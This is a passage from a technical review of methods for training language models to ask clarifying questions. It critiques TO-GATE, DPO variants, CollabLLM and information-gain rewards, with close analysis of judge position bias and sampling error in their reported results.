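| ETO | Whole trajectories | Equal |
| DMPO | Whole trajectories | Higher for early turns |
| SDPO | Matching segments of equal length | Equal within the segment, zero outside it |
| TO-GATE | All the questions, and the final responses | Equal across questions, with a separate weight for the response |

Song, Yin and colleagues (2024), in *Trial and Error*, tested exploration-based trajectory optimisation (ETO) on a simulated shopping website, science experiments and household tasks. They first train an agent to imitate expert trajectories, then let it attempt the tasks, and then use DPO to train it on pairs of one successful and one failed trajectory. They compute a trajectory's probability by multiplying the probabilities of the agent's actions, leaving out the environment's replies. TO-GATE's derivation follows theirs almost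 line by line. Dou and Liu call ETO "Extended Turn-level Optimization" and say it applies the loss to each turn, but ETO's main version compares whole trajectories.

Song and colleagues also tried comparing individual steps. On the shopping task, the average reward out of 100 was 63.1 after imitation alone, 67.4 with whole trajectories and 8.3 with single steps. A lower learning rate and a higher $\beta$ raised the single-step result to 62.8, still no better than imitation alone. They suspect that they judged the steps inaccurately because they had only the final reward to go by, which doesn't show which step was at fault.

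One of their experiments is particularly relevant because, like TO-GATE, it used no expert data. The untrained agent scored 17.9 on the shopping task. DPO on the agent's own attempts lowered this to 12.5, while fine-tuning on its successful attempts raised it to 48.4. Fine-tuning first and then applying DPO gave 51.2. This supports TO-GATE's order of training, but it also shows that imitating the good attempts can account for most of the gain. With expert data, the agent improved for two rounds on the shopping and science tasks and then got worse, which Song and colleagues attribute to reusing the same tasks and expert trajectories. TO-GATE generates new good conversations in every loop, so it may be less prone to this.

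Shi, Yuan and colleagues (2024) introduce DMPO in *Direct Multi-Turn Preference Optimization for Language Agents*. They consider a drift penalty that applies at every turn. Each turn then has its own partition function, which depends on the history so far. Two conversations have different histories as soon as the user gives different answers, so the partition functions don't cancel. Shi and colleagues instead penalise drift in how often the agent encounters each combination of history and action. All turns then share a single $Z$, but the sum contains one copy of it per turn, so it cancels only between trajectories of equal length. DMPO therefore divides each sum by a factor that depends on the number of turns.

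The resulting loss puts more weight on early turns. With three turns and a discount factor of 0.5 (which makes each turn's reward count half as much as the one before), the weights are 1, 0.43 and 0.14. This could suit elicitation when the first question sets the direction, but a decisive last question would count for little. On the shopping task, DMPO barely beat ETO, scoring 0.701 against 0.698 on a scale from 0 to 1. On science tasks of familiar types, it scored 0.724 against 0.685. Shi and colleagues concede that no loss of this kind can rigorously optimise the intended goal in changing multi-turn environments, and they present theirs as a good approximation.

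*SDPO* (Ma, Kong and colleagues, 2025) argues against comparing whole conversations. A failed conversation usually contains some turns that were fine, and training penalises those too. A successful one may have succeeded only because the other speaker behaved differently. The paper's method, segment-level direct preference optimisation, uses GPT-4o to find the turn where a failed conversation went wrong. It then samples five new continuations from just before that turn and keeps the best one if it improves on the original. GPT-4o selects the segment responsible for the improvement, and DPO compares it with an equally long segment of the failed conversation.

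Ma and colleagues tested this in SOTOPIA, where language models play characters with private goals, for example in a negotiation. When two copies of the trained model talked to each other, they scored 8.56 out of 10 for achieving their goals with SDPO, 8.29 with ETO, 8.28 with DMPO and 7.95 with DPO on single turns. Each figure comes from one test run. SDPO relies on GPT-4o to find the right turn. Three of the researchers checked 40 of its choices and, on average, judged 27.3 correct, 10.7 ambiguous and 2.0 wrong.

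Equal segment length mattered in these tests. Training collapsed when the failed segment had three turns and the successful one had one, and also when they had five and three. When the failed segment had one turn and the successful one had three, the score was 7.77, slightly below the 7.81 from imitation alone. TO-GATE's conversations have one to three rounds, and its algorithm does not require the best and the worst to be equally long. A longer conversation will usually reveal more, so the best would often be the longer one. But ETO does not control length either, and it still worked reasonably well in the same tests.

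Ma and colleagues present SDPO's loss as a rigorous alternative to DMPO, but it does not seem to follow from their formulas, so the experiments are a better reason to use it than the proof. The probability of reaching a given turn includes the probabilities of the model's choices at every earlier turn. Adding up the turns should therefore count the early choices several times, which is one reason DMPO gives them more weight, but SDPO's loss counts each turn once.

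### What the score cannot tell about a single question

TO-GATE gives each conversation a single score, which cannot show which questions earned it. Suppose these are Reece's best and worst conversations.

| Turn | Best conversation | Worst conversation |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | "What do you like to read?" – "Crime noir, and the classics." | "What do you like to read?" – "All sorts, really." |
| 2 | "Which novel did you last enjoy, and why?" – He describes it at length. | "Where do you usually read?" – "In the evenings, by the fire." |
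| 3 | "Hardback or paperback?" – "Paperback." | "Is there an author you often reread?" – "Nobody comes to mind." |

The first question is the same in both conversations, so it cancels in the DPO loss, even though much of the difference in score comes from Reece's answers to it. The second pair of questions pushes the model in the right direction, but the third wrongly makes the pointless question about paperbacks more likely and the sensible question about authors less likely.

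*RTPO* (2026), a study of reinforcement learning over several turns, explains why the final score is a poor guide to any one turn. Conversations that start from the same request can differ greatly by the third turn, so the score mixes the effect of the third question with everything before it and chance afterwards. *Agentic Multi-Turn Reasoning* (2026) similarly finds that DPO on whole trajectories gives only coarse guidance, although it credits the method with being stable and not needing a separate reward for each step.

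Over many pairs, some of these errors should average out, which gives TO-GATE an advantage over imitation alone. If the paperback question appears as often in the worst conversations as in the best, DPO's pushes in the two directions will roughly cancel. If it appears more often in the worst, the model will learn to avoid it. However, training will still reinforce a pointless question that tends to accompany good ones. The weaknesses of the gold response also affect TO-GATE, such as credit for asking about Zara's irrelevant hobbies.

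To find out what one question contributed, a system has to keep the earlier conversation fixed and compare what follows when it asks different questions.

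## What the TO-GATE experiments show

TO-GATE's derivation does not guarantee better questions, so the case for the method depends on its test results. GPT-4 rated the trained model's final responses above the untrained model's about five times out of six. It is less certain whether TO-GATE also beats STaR-GATE, and the answer depends on which base model is trained.

### The set-up and the main result

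Dou and Liu take their requests from the same dataset as STaR-GATE and split them in the same way, with 500 requests and 100 personas for training and 50 requests and 10 personas for testing. They train two Questioners, one from Mistral-7B and one from Gemma-7B. Mixtral-8x7B plays the user, and GPT-4 is both the Oracle and the judge.

The experiments compare TO-GATE with a retrained STaR-GATE and with DPO alone, which uses TO-GATE's settings but skips the supervised fine-tuning. Each method trains for four loops, and its best model is then judged against the original Questioner, which also asks the user questions before it responds. The win rates therefore measure the gain over a prompted questioner like GATE's, though this one is built on a small and now dated model.

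GPT-4 judges each pair of responses twice, once with the trained model's response first and once with it second. Dou and Liu call this dual-pass evaluation and report the average of the two win rates.

| Questioner | Method | Average (%) | Trained response first (%) | Trained response second (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B | STaR-GATE | 73.83 | 82.00 | 65.67 |
| Mistral-7B | DPO alone | 61.33 | 73.66 | 49.00 |
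| Mistral-7B | TO-GATE | 83.15 | 89.90 | 76.33 |
| Gemma-7B | STaR-GATE | 77.76 | 86.00 | 69.33 |
| Gemma-7B | DPO alone | 56.57 | 67.00 | 46.15 |
| Gemma-7B | TO-GATE | 81.50 | 86.00 | 77.00 |

In their abstract, Dou and Liu claim a 9.32% improvement on standard benchmarks. This figure applies only to Mistral and is in percentage points, the difference between 83.15 and 73.83. On Gemma the lead is 3.74 points, or 3.83 after correcting what looks like a slip, since 86.00 and 69.33 average 77.67, not 77.76. TO-GATE's score of 89.90 appears as 89.97 in the ablation table. 89.97 is probably right, because only it gives an average of 83.15.

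GPT-4 never compared TO-GATE's responses directly with STaR-GATE's, but the Bradley–Terry model gives a rough estimate of the result. If each method's win rate against the original model reflects a fixed strength, TO-GATE would beat STaR-GATE about 64% of the time on Mistral and 56% on Gemma. TO-GATE's 83% win rate against the original model mostly reflects how weak that model was, so these estimates better describe its advantage over STaR-GATE.

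DPO alone did worst on both base models. Dou and Liu attribute this to noise in the automatically generated conversations, which they think does less harm once supervised fine-tuning has given the model a better start. This fits the results with ETO, although DPO alone made the untrained agent worse in those experiments and still produced an improvement here.

### How much the order of the responses matters

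GPT-4 favoured whichever response came first. On Mistral, TO-GATE's win rate fell by 13.6 points when its responses came second instead of first, and the win rate of DPO alone fell by 24.7 points. When its responses came second, DPO alone did not beat the original model.

Averaging the two passes corrects the overall score for the judge's position bias. A judge that always chose the first response would give the trained model 100% in one pass and 0% in the other. The average would be 50%, which is the right score when verdicts carry no information about quality. Andukuri and colleagues put the responses in random order, which gives the same result on average, but one model's responses may come first more often by chance. Dual-pass evaluation removes that imbalance but requires twice as many judgments.

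However, the average does not show how many of the wins depend on the order of the responses. On Mistral, TO-GATE lost 10.0% of the cases when its response came first and 23.7% when it came second. If it lost no case in both orders, it won 66.3% of the cases in both. If every case it lost when first was also lost when second, it won 76.3% in both. The same arithmetic gives a range for each method.

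| Questioner | Method | Drop when second (points) | Odds of winning, first ÷ second | Won in both orders (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B | STaR-GATE | 16.3 | 2.4 | 48–66 |
| Mistral-7B | DPO alone | 24.7 | 2.9 | 23–49 |
| Mistral-7B | TO-GATE | 13.6 | 2.8 | 66–76 |
| Gemma-7B | STaR-GATE | 16.7 | 2.7 | 55–69 |
| Gemma-7B | DPO alone | 20.9 | 2.4 | 13–46 |
| Gemma-7B | TO-GATE | 9.0 | 1.8 | 63–77 |

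DPO alone has an average win rate of 61% on Mistral, but it won in both response orders in fewer than half of the cases. TO-GATE did better on these consistent wins, and its lowest possible share on Mistral is slightly above STaR-GATE's highest. On Gemma, the two methods' ranges overlap. They did equally well there when their responses came first, so TO-GATE's whole lead comes from the pass where the responses came second.

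On Mistral, coming first multiplied the odds of winning by 2.9 for DPO and by 2.8 for TO-GATE, so the judge's preference for the first response was about equally strong for both. DPO's responses were closer in quality to the original model's, so the same preference changed more verdicts and caused a much larger drop in points. Earlier work cited in *Am I More Pointwise or Pairwise?* (2026) also found that the quality gap between two responses has a large effect on order bias.

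Averaging also slightly understates the differences. Cai, Fan and colleagues (2026), in *DIAL*, model a judge's verdict as the sum of a real preference $\Delta$ and an order effect $b$:

$$\log\frac{p}{1-p} = \Delta \pm b,$$

where $p$ is the probability that the judge prefers the trained model's response. The sign is plus when that response comes first and minus when it comes second. They prove that averaging the two probabilities never changes which side is ahead but pulls the result towards 50%. Averaging the log-odds instead cancels $b$ exactly. If every case had the same $\Delta$, this would raise TO-GATE's win rate on Mistral from 83.2% to 84.3% and STaR-GATE's from 73.8% to 74.7%. The correction is small, and it leaves the ranking as it was.

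Order bias varies so much between judges that no fixed correction would work. In *BayesJudge* (2026), a study of verdicts on text summaries, Claude-Haiku-4.5 chose whichever response came second in both orders in 794 of the 908 comparisons that order affected, and GPT-4o-mini did so in 273 of 329. *Are We on the Right Way to Assessing LLM-as-a-Judge?* (2025) swapped the answers in 1,120 pairs and found that the verdict failed to reverse 25% of the time for Gemini-2.5-Flash-Lite, 44% for a small Qwen model and 76% for Llama3-8B.

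Dou and Liu's own order effect is reversed in the test of λ, the weight on the response loss. With λ at 2, the trained model won 74.28% of cases in the pass labelled as showing its response first and 83.04% in the other pass. Dou and Liu may have swapped the column labels or used a different version of the judge. Swapped labels would not affect the averages.

Dou and Liu say that dual-pass evaluation eliminates position bias, but judging each pair in both orders leaves other biases in place. *Am I More Pointwise or Pairwise?* lists two that could matter here: a preference for longer responses and one for text by the judge itself or a closely related model. GPT-4 also wrote the gold responses that determined which conversations TO-GATE learned from, so the training may have favoured whatever GPT-4 prefers. Cai and colleagues stress that a judge without order bias can still disagree with people.

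*How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) gives a correction for judges that make mistakes:

$$\theta = \frac{p + q_0 - 1}{q_0 + q_1 - 1}.$$

Here $p$ is the measured win rate, $q_1$ the share of truly better responses that the judge rates as better, and $q_0$ the share of truly worse ones that it rates as worse. If $q_0$ and $q_1$ were both 90% for GPT-4, TO-GATE's 83% on Mistral would correspond to a true win rate of 91%, and STaR-GATE's 74% would correspond to 80%, widening the gap from 9 points to 11. The true gap could also be narrower than reported if GPT-4 wrongly preferred TO-GATE's responses more often than STaR-GATE's. Estimating $q_0$ and $q_1$ requires a sample of cases that people have judged, and Dou and Liu do not have one.

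### How large the sampling error might be

Dou and Liu report no error bars and do not give the number of cases behind the main results. The number was probably about 300, because all but two of the percentages in the main table and the ablations match a whole number of wins out of 300, and the other two match a whole number out of 299. Andukuri and colleagues also based each win rate on about 300 cases.

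Assuming 300 independent cases, the standard error of an average over both passes is at most 1.9 points for TO-GATE on Mistral and 2.3 for STaR-GATE. The exact values depend on how often a method won the same case in both orders. The approximate 95% intervals below use these upper limits and treat the two methods' errors as independent.

| Comparison | Difference (points) | Approximate 95% interval |
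|---|---|---|
| TO-GATE over STaR-GATE, Mistral | 9.3 | 3.6 to 15.1 |
| TO-GATE over STaR-GATE, Gemma | 3.8 | −1.9 to 9.6 |
| TO-GATE over its version without the clarification resolver | 5.7 | 0.0 to 11.3 |
| TO-GATE over its version without the summarizer | 2.2 | −3.2 to 7.5 |

The lead on Mistral is unlikely to be due to which cases happened to be chosen, but the lead on Gemma could be. If both methods were tested on the same requests and personas, the real intervals may be somewhat narrower, because an easy case would help both.

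Other sources of error would widen these intervals. The test set has only ten personas, so 300 cases mean about 30 for each. If TO-GATE's advantage varied slightly by persona, with a correlation of 0.05 between cases that share one, the standard error would grow by more than half, and the interval for Mistral would start at about zero. The intervals also don't account for the randomness of training, and a second run of either method might have ended a few points higher or lower.

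Choosing the best of four models makes the reported score somewhat too high. The data have no separate validation set, so the choice presumably relied on the test results. If all four models were equally good and their errors independent, the best score would be about one standard error too high, or roughly two points. This affects the comparison between methods less, because each method had the same advantage.

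### The ablations and the weight on the response

Dou and Liu removed the parts of TO-GATE one at a time on Mistral to see what each contributes. The win rate fell from 83.15% to 77.50% without the clarification resolver, which trains the questions, and to 81.00% without the summarizer, which gives the final response its own weighted loss. They conclude that the quality of the questions matters more.

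The data support this but do not establish it. The drop without the summarizer is well within sampling error, so the summarizer may contribute nothing. The 3.5-point difference between the two reduced versions could also be chance.

Both still scored above STaR-GATE's 73.83%. Without the clarification resolver, TO-GATE led by 3.7 points, so some of its advantage may come from something other than training on better and worse questions. One possible source is that TO-GATE trains each model from the previous one instead of restarting from the original. Dou and Liu do not report a version that keeps the supervised fine-tuning and starts each loop from the previous model but leaves out DPO, which would show how much the worst conversations add.

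The ablations also measure the questions only through the trained model's own responses. STaR-GATE tested the original model's responses to the trained model's conversations, and the win rate peaked at only 57%. Dou and Liu did not repeat this test. A similar result for TO-GATE would suggest that much of its gain comes from how it writes the response.

The test of λ compares four values after one loop of training.

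| λ | Average win rate (%) |
|---|---|
| 1 | 77.72 |
| 2 | 78.66 |
| 3 | 77.20 |
| 6 | 75.61 |

Dou and Liu choose 2 and attribute the decline at higher values to too little emphasis on the questions. The best two settings differ by less than one point, far too little to show which is better. Even the three-point difference between 2 and 6 could be chance. None of the win rates behind these averages corresponds to a whole number of wins out of 300, so this test probably used a different number of cases from the main one.

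The uncertainty about λ also affects the main results. The June 2025 and AAAI versions give different values of λ (0.33 and 2) and different sampling procedures, yet both report the same Mistral win rates to two decimal places. Retraining the model with new settings would almost certainly have changed these rates, so Dou and Liu probably changed only the description of the experiment. It is unclear which description is correct.

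### What changed from loop to loop

The score of the gold response, which measures the questions alone, rose through the first three loops. The June 2025 version stopped there, and Dou and Liu expected further training to bring more improvement. They added a fourth loop for the AAAI version, but the score fell. TO-GATE scored the highest of the three methods throughout.

TO-GATE generates new conversations in every loop but reuses the same 500 requests and 100 personas, so the model may start to learn questions that suit those in particular. It could also be drifting too far from the original model. The fall could also be noise, since it occurred only once and was reported without error bars.

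The responses stopped keeping pace with the questions even earlier, after the second loop. Dou and Liu acknowledge this and argue that the separate response loss lets TO-GATE benefit from better questions anyway. The ablation gives only weak support for this argument, because removing the summarizer reduced performance only slightly.

### Sorting cases by question and response

After each loop, Dou and Liu also drew 300 test cases at random for each method and sorted them by whether the questions were good and whether the response was good. Good questions usually went with good responses. TO-GATE had more cases than the other methods in which both were good, and fewer in which a good response followed bad questions. Dou and Liu infer that TO-GATE has learned to reason from the answers to the response.

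This inference needs a comparison with what would happen if question quality and response quality were unrelated. In that case, if 80% of conversations had good questions and 83% of responses were good, the 300 cases would divide roughly as follows.

| | Good response | Bad response |
|---|---|---|
| Good questions | 199 | 41 |
| Bad questions | 50 | 10 |

Good questions go with good responses in most of these cases too, because both are common. If 90% of the questions were good, the number in the top left cell would rise to 224 and the one below it would fall to 25, still without any connection between the quality of the questions and the quality of the responses. A better test is whether responses are good more often after good questions than after bad ones. In the invented table, the share of good responses is 83% in both rows. Dou and Liu present their counts in a bar chart and discuss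 them, but don't make this comparison.

In some cases, the trained model asks bad questions but still gives a good response. If it can beat the original model after learning little about the user, it must be doing so through general quality or style. For example, it might give Reece a clear, friendly list of popular novels that GPT-4 prefers to a clumsier list from the original model. This would count as a win for TO-GATE even though the questions didn't contribute to it.

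### Missing comparisons

Testing the trained model without questions would help to settle this. It would respond to the bare request, and GPT-4 would compare that response with the original model's usual one. If the trained model still won 75% of the time, its questions would account for only about eight of the 33 points that separate TO-GATE from an even split on Mistral. If it won half the time, the whole gain would depend on the conversation. Andukuri and colleagues ran partial checks of this kind by also scoring the gold response with no conversation and with answers from the wrong persona, but Dou and Liu report neither check.

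Dou and Liu's experiments also leave out methods that choose questions by expected information gain. One such method, OPEN, was available and appears in their review of earlier work, though it would have needed adapting because it handles only a fixed list of features. Without this comparison, there is no evidence on whether trajectory training produces better questions than calculating information gain at each turn. The experiments omit ETO, DMPO and SDPO too, although Dou and Liu discuss all three. Any of them could have replaced TO-GATE's loss on the same conversations, which would have shown whether TO-GATE's way of handling several turns is a good one.

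No people took part as users or judges. In the June 2025 version, Dou and Liu list the simulated conversations as a limitation and say that real elicitation could be "slightly different". STaR-GATE's win rate fell when another language model played the user, so the difference with real users may be more than slight. Dou and Liu use Mixtral as the Roleplayer in both training and testing, and report no results with another model in that role.

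No independent replication of TO-GATE appears to have been published by October 2026. The AAAI version links to the code, which may show what value of λ the experiments used and whether the model saw the conversation when TO-GATE computed the probability of a response. A replication would not need much hardware, since Dou and Liu trained their models on two A100 graphics processors. The most useful additions would be several training runs per method and far more than ten test personas.

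## Rewarding a question by the conversation that follows it

Because TO-GATE scores whole conversations, a useless question such as "Hardback or paperback?" gets credit whenever it appears in a good conversation. To score a single question, a system can stop the conversation just before that question, try several questions there and simulate what follows each one. The earlier conversation is the same in every case, so any difference in the outcomes comes from the question or from chance.

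Suppose Reece has just said that he likes crime noir and the classics. For each of two questions it could ask next, the system simulates the rest of the conversation three times and scores each final response from 0 to 1. The scores in this example are invented.

| Next question | First run | Second run | Third run | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Which novel did you last enjoy, and why?" | 0.8 | 0.6 | 0.7 | 0.70 |
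| "Hardback or paperback?" | 0.6 | 0.3 | 0.6 | 0.50 |

The paperback question sometimes leads to a decent recommendation because the assistant asks a better question afterwards. With only one run of each, the two questions could have tied at 0.6. On average, asking about the novel scores 0.20 higher at this point in the conversation.

Averaging also reduces TO-GATE's bias towards questions with unpredictable answers, which comes from picking the single best of ten conversations.

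### One question and one later answer

Zhang, Knox and Choi (2024), in *Modeling Future Conversation Turns to Teach LLMs to Ask Clarifying Questions*, tested this on the shortest case, a single clarifying question followed by an answer. Like Su and Cardie, they suspected that training discourages questions, because annotators usually compare single replies and a confident answer looks more complete than a question. Zhang and colleagues therefore postponed judging the reply until the user had responded and the model had answered.

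The researchers used factual queries for which several people had supplied the answers they expected, and turned each expected answer into one simulated user. The model wrote six candidate questions, every user replied to each one, and a second model then answered the original query. A question's score was the share of users who got the answer they expected. For a query with three readings, a question that leads to the right answer for two of the three users scores 0.67, while a direct answer that suits only one scores 0.33. The researchers ranked the candidates by score, turned the rankings into pairs, and trained on them with DPO.

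They compared this score with two others. One was an existing reward model's rating of the question, made without the conversation that followed. The other was the probability of the expected answers after the users' replies, which is close to STaR-GATE's gold-response score. The table gives the accuracy of the final answers as an F1 score, which rises when the system finds more of the expected answers and falls when it adds wrong ones.

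| Training | Llama2-7B | Llama3-8B | Gemma-7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answers directly, no question | 21.1 | 24.8 | 21.1 |
| Imitates example questions | 25.9 | 31.5 | 28.8 |
| DPO, question rated by itself | 28.3 | 30.9 | 29.5 |
| DPO, probability of the expected answers | 27.2 | 35.9 | 31.5 |
| DPO, accuracy of the later answer | 32.8 | 36.5 | 33.9 |

For each base model, the same second model wrote the answers after every kind of question, so the differences among the last four rows come from the questions. Scoring by the later answer did best with all three models. Its lead over the probability score was 5.6 points with Llama2 but only 0.6 with Llama3. A system that elicits preferences may have to use something like the probability score, because a book recommendation, unlike a factual answer, usually can't be checked.

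The gain over answering directly is probably inflated, because the simulated users could see the expected answer while replying. The researchers discarded replies that contained it, but a reply can strongly hint at the answer without naming it. With Llama2, accuracy rose from 25.4 to 38.3 even on queries with only one reading. Zhang and colleagues conclude that clarifying questions can also help a model recover the right answer to a clear query, but such hints may explain some of the rise.

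### How CollabLLM scores a reply

Zhang and colleagues stop after one question and name longer conversations as future work. In *CollabLLM*, Wu, Galley and colleagues (2025) look further ahead and score any reply the assistant might give, whether a question, a draft or a suggestion. They compute the score, which they call a multiturn-aware reward, in four steps.

1. The assistant writes several possible replies to the conversation so far.
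2. For each reply, the assistant and a simulated user continue the conversation for up to two more turns. They do this three times.
3. A formula scores each of the three conversations.
4. The average of the three scores is the reply's reward.

In symbols, the reward for reply $m$ after conversation $h$ is

$$\mathrm{MR}(m \mid h, g) = \mathbb{E}_{f}\big[R(h, m, f \mid g)\big],$$

where $g$ is the user's goal and $f$ is what follows the reply. The score of a conversation has three parts:

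$$R = S - \min(\lambda N,\, 1) + J.$$

$S$ is success at the task, such as whether the latest solution to a maths problem is correct. $N$ is the number of tokens the user reads and writes, and $\lambda$ is the penalty per token. $J$ is another language model's rating, from 0 to 1, of how engaging the assistant is.

For code and maths, $\lambda$ is 0.0005, so the penalty for 1,000 tokens is 0.5, half the reward for a correct maths answer. For documents, which vary more in length, $\lambda$ is 0.0001. The penalty is capped at 1, which code and maths conversations reach at 2,000 tokens. In tests, even the best trained model generated an average of 2,370 tokens in a maths conversation. If conversations in training were as long, many would have passed 2,000 tokens, after which extra tokens do not increase the penalty.

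One of the paper's examples shows why looking ahead matters. A user asks for a function that splits a text file into words with NLTK, a Python library. The untrained assistant writes the function immediately, but also converts everything to lower case and removes common words, which the user never asked for. In the alternative reply, the assistant asks which tokenizer the user wants and how to handle errors. A reward for immediate helpfulness gives the first reply a higher score because it looks more complete. A reward for immediate success gives both replies zero, since one is wrong and the other contains no function. The multiturn-aware reward scores the questions much higher, because the user's answers lead to a correct function within the next two turns.

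GPT-4o-mini played the user, with access to the finished document or the full problem. The team prompted it to be vague at first, save effort and make occasional mistakes. GPT-4o wrote the replies for the initial training data, and the conversation continued from the highest-scoring reply at each turn. The team fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B on this data. In the online DPO version, the model then generated new replies and trained on pairs of better and worse ones.

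Three simulations per reply give a rough estimate of its quality. Suppose one reply is truly better than another by 0.1, and individual simulation scores have a standard deviation of 0.2. Three simulations of each reply would rank the two correctly about 73% of the time, and ten would do so about 87% of the time. Training can still work with some wrong pairs, since many of the errors cancel out, and more simulations take more computation. Users never wait for the simulations, because the trained model replies without running them.

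Wu and colleagues call the reward causal, in contrast to methods that score finished conversations and learn which replies tend to accompany good ones. That description is fair as long as it means effects on the simulated user. If GPT-4o-mini answers a question more patiently than people would, the reward will overestimate the question's effect on people.

### CollabLLM in simulation

The researchers tested the model on editing documents to match 100 existing articles, and on solving 600 programming problems and 200 hard maths problems. They compared it with the original Llama, with and without a prompt to ask questions and be proactive. They scored the documents with BLEU, which measures how much the wording overlaps with the existing article, so an equally good article in different words would score low.

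| Task | Measure | Original | Prompted | CollabLLM, online DPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Documents | BLEU | 32.2 | 35.0 | 36.8 |
| | Tokens generated | 2,490 | 2,180 | 2,000 |
| | Interactivity (0–100) | 46.0 | 62.0 | 92.0 |
| Code | Tests passed (%) | 9.3 | 11.0 | 13.0 |
| | Tokens generated | 1,590 | 1,510 | 1,310 |
| | Interactivity (0–100) | 22.0 | 33.7 | 52.0 |
| Maths | Correct (%) | 11.0 | 12.5 | 16.5 |
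| | Tokens generated | 3,400 | 2,900 | 2,370 |
| | Interactivity (0–100) | 44.0 | 46.0 | 60.0 |

The paper reports an average relative improvement in task performance of 18.5% over the prompted model. The absolute gains are between 1.8 and 4.0 points. The 4-point gain on maths is eight more problems solved out of 200, which is only slightly more than one standard error if the two models' results are independent. The gain on code is about as uncertain. The fact that performance improved on all three tasks while the conversations got shorter is better evidence than any one result.

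Interactivity improved most, but it is the least informative measure of the questions. Claude 3.5 Sonnet rated interactivity using instructions that give the top mark to an assistant that "asks all relevant questions". The training reward also included an interactivity rating, so the model was tested on something close to what it was trained on.

Wu and colleagues also used different rewards to train versions of the model on documents. The three versions rewarded for results one, two or three turns ahead all did better than those rewarded only for the immediate reply, and two turns gave the best balance of performance and computation. The paper does not include a version rewarded for whole conversations, as in STaR-GATE and TO-GATE. It therefore shows that looking ahead helps, but not that crediting each reply separately works better than giving the conversation one score.

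The trained model also asks too often. Without further training, the version trained on code had to decide when to ask for clarification of questions about a passage of text. It asked for clarification on 53% of the ambiguous questions, compared with 16% for the original model. But it answered only 72% of the clear questions directly, compared with 90% for the original. Part of the improvement on ambiguous questions therefore comes from asking more often in general.

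### CollabLLM with 201 people

In the user study, 201 people recruited through Amazon Mechanical Turk wrote a blog post, a story or a personal statement with one of the three assistants. They first answered a few questions about their topic, so that they started with only a rough idea, and then talked to the assistant for at least eight turns. Afterwards they rated the document and the conversation from 1 to 10.

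| | Original | CollabLLM |
|---|---|---|
| Rated the document 8 or higher | 88.5% | 91.4% |
| Rated the document 9 or higher | 39.3% | 56.9% |
| Found the assistant highly engaging | 42.6% | 63.8% |

People also took 10.4% less time with CollabLLM than with the original model, and 15.6% less than with the prompted one. The prompted model wasted time by asking unnecessary questions, and one participant complained that it "asked me the same questions over and over". But another participant had to give CollabLLM the same information more than once.

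The abstract reports a 17.6% increase in user satisfaction. This appears to be the percentage-point difference between 56.9% and 39.3% in the document ratings. The percentages are consistent with groups of 58 people for CollabLLM and 61 for the original model. At those sizes, the approximate 95% interval is 0 to 35 points for the 17.6-point difference in satisfaction and 4 to 39 points for the 21.2-point difference in engagement. People probably did prefer CollabLLM, but the size of the difference is very uncertain.

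This is still stronger evidence than STaR-GATE or TO-GATE has, because real people answered the questions and judged documents they had wanted written. But CollabLLM also drafts, suggests and edits, and the ratings don't separate the effect of these from the effect of its questions.

### Is separate credit necessary?

One of the largest improvements in asking questions came from training without separate credit for each question. M R and colleagues removed details from full descriptions of pictures, had a model rewrite what remained as a natural request, and rewarded the assistant for the share of removed details that appeared in its final description. For each request, the assistant held 32 conversations with a simulated user. The training procedure subtracted the average reward from each conversation's reward and applied the difference to everything the assistant had written in that conversation,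 including both useful and useless questions.

This training raised the share of details recovered by about 50 percentage points (discussed in the section on STaR-GATE). Without any questions, the original model recovered 14.8% and the trained one 13.6%, so the training improved the model's questioning rather than its guessing.

Comparing 32 conversations probably achieves much of what crediting each question separately would, because the rewards and penalties for a pointless question tend to cancel out. The same happens in TO-GATE, but less reliably, since it uses only two of its ten conversations. The reward also suits the method, because each detail counts separately and the simulated user is told to reveal only what the assistant asks about, so almost every good question raises the total. Separate credit should matter more when a conversation is long or when its outcome depends on one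 decisive question. Testing both kinds of reward on the same task would show how much difference it makes.

### Training on information gain

Expected information gain scores each question separately, without simulating the rest of the conversation. BED-LLM calculates it for every candidate question at every turn, while the user waits. Two papers from 2026 instead use it as a training reward, so that the model learns to ask informative questions directly. Both use Twenty Questions as the training task.

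Hartmann and colleagues call their method ASIG. Its reward adds the information gain of the next question, between 0 and 1, to an outcome score over that question and the two turns after it. Each turn scores 5 if the model names the target and −1 otherwise. Each turn counts 0.9 times as much as the one before, and the method divides the weighted sum by 2.71, the sum of the weights, so that looking at three turns doesn't inflate the score. Suppose a question gains 0.8 bits and the model names the target two turns later. The outcome score is (−1 − 0.9 + 0.81 × 5) ÷ 2.71 = 0.79, and the total reward is 1.59. If the model doesn't name the target within the three turns, the outcome score is −1 and the total reward is −0.2.

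ASIG therefore rewards a question for the information it gains immediately and for success within three turns. A question that gains no information itself but sets up a very informative one gets credit only if it helps the model name the target within those three turns. The outcome score outweighs the information gain, and the first half of training uses the outcome score alone. Hartmann and colleagues leave measuring each one's contribution to future work.

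The training more than doubled the success rate of a 7-billion-parameter model on animals and plants not seen in training. With a 14-billion-parameter model, the gains over prompting were only 4.2 points on animals and 1.8 on plants. ASIG did better than the paper's version of BED-LLM on animals with both models, but not on plants, and ran far faster.

To compute the reward, ASIG estimates information gain from the trained model's own list of possible targets and its own predictions of the answers, which can be poor in a small model. Kriz and colleagues' method, AR-BED, instead uses a fixed list of 200 animals and GPT-5's probabilities that each would get a yes, a no or a maybe. AR-BED also trains the reasoning the model writes before each question. A version trained to ask without reasoning improved on animals but did worse than the untrained model on plants.

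AR-BED solved more games than the prompted model on animals, plants, celebrities and countries, though it had trained only on animals. It also beat BED-LLM on most of these categories, and took 39 seconds per game compared with BED-LLM's 2,376. It did better than ASIG on three of the four categories and about as well on celebrities, but Kriz and colleagues had trained ASIG without the outcome score that makes up much of its original reward.

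The main version of AR-BED looks only one step ahead. Another version adds up the information gained over several questions, giving each question half the weight of the one before. This solves the restaurant problem from the section on OPEN and BED-LLM. Asking about the partner and then about shared taste scores 0 + 0.5 × 1 = 0.50, while asking twice whether the user likes spicy food scores 0.28 + 0.5 × 0.18 = 0.37. However, the reward in training depends on what the model currently tends to ask next, so the question about the partner is rewarded only if the model sometimes follows it with the question about shared taste.

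In an artificial task designed so that the first step reveals nothing by itself, the two-step version learned to take that step and did much better than the one-step version. In ordinary Twenty Questions, looking further ahead brought smaller and less consistent gains.

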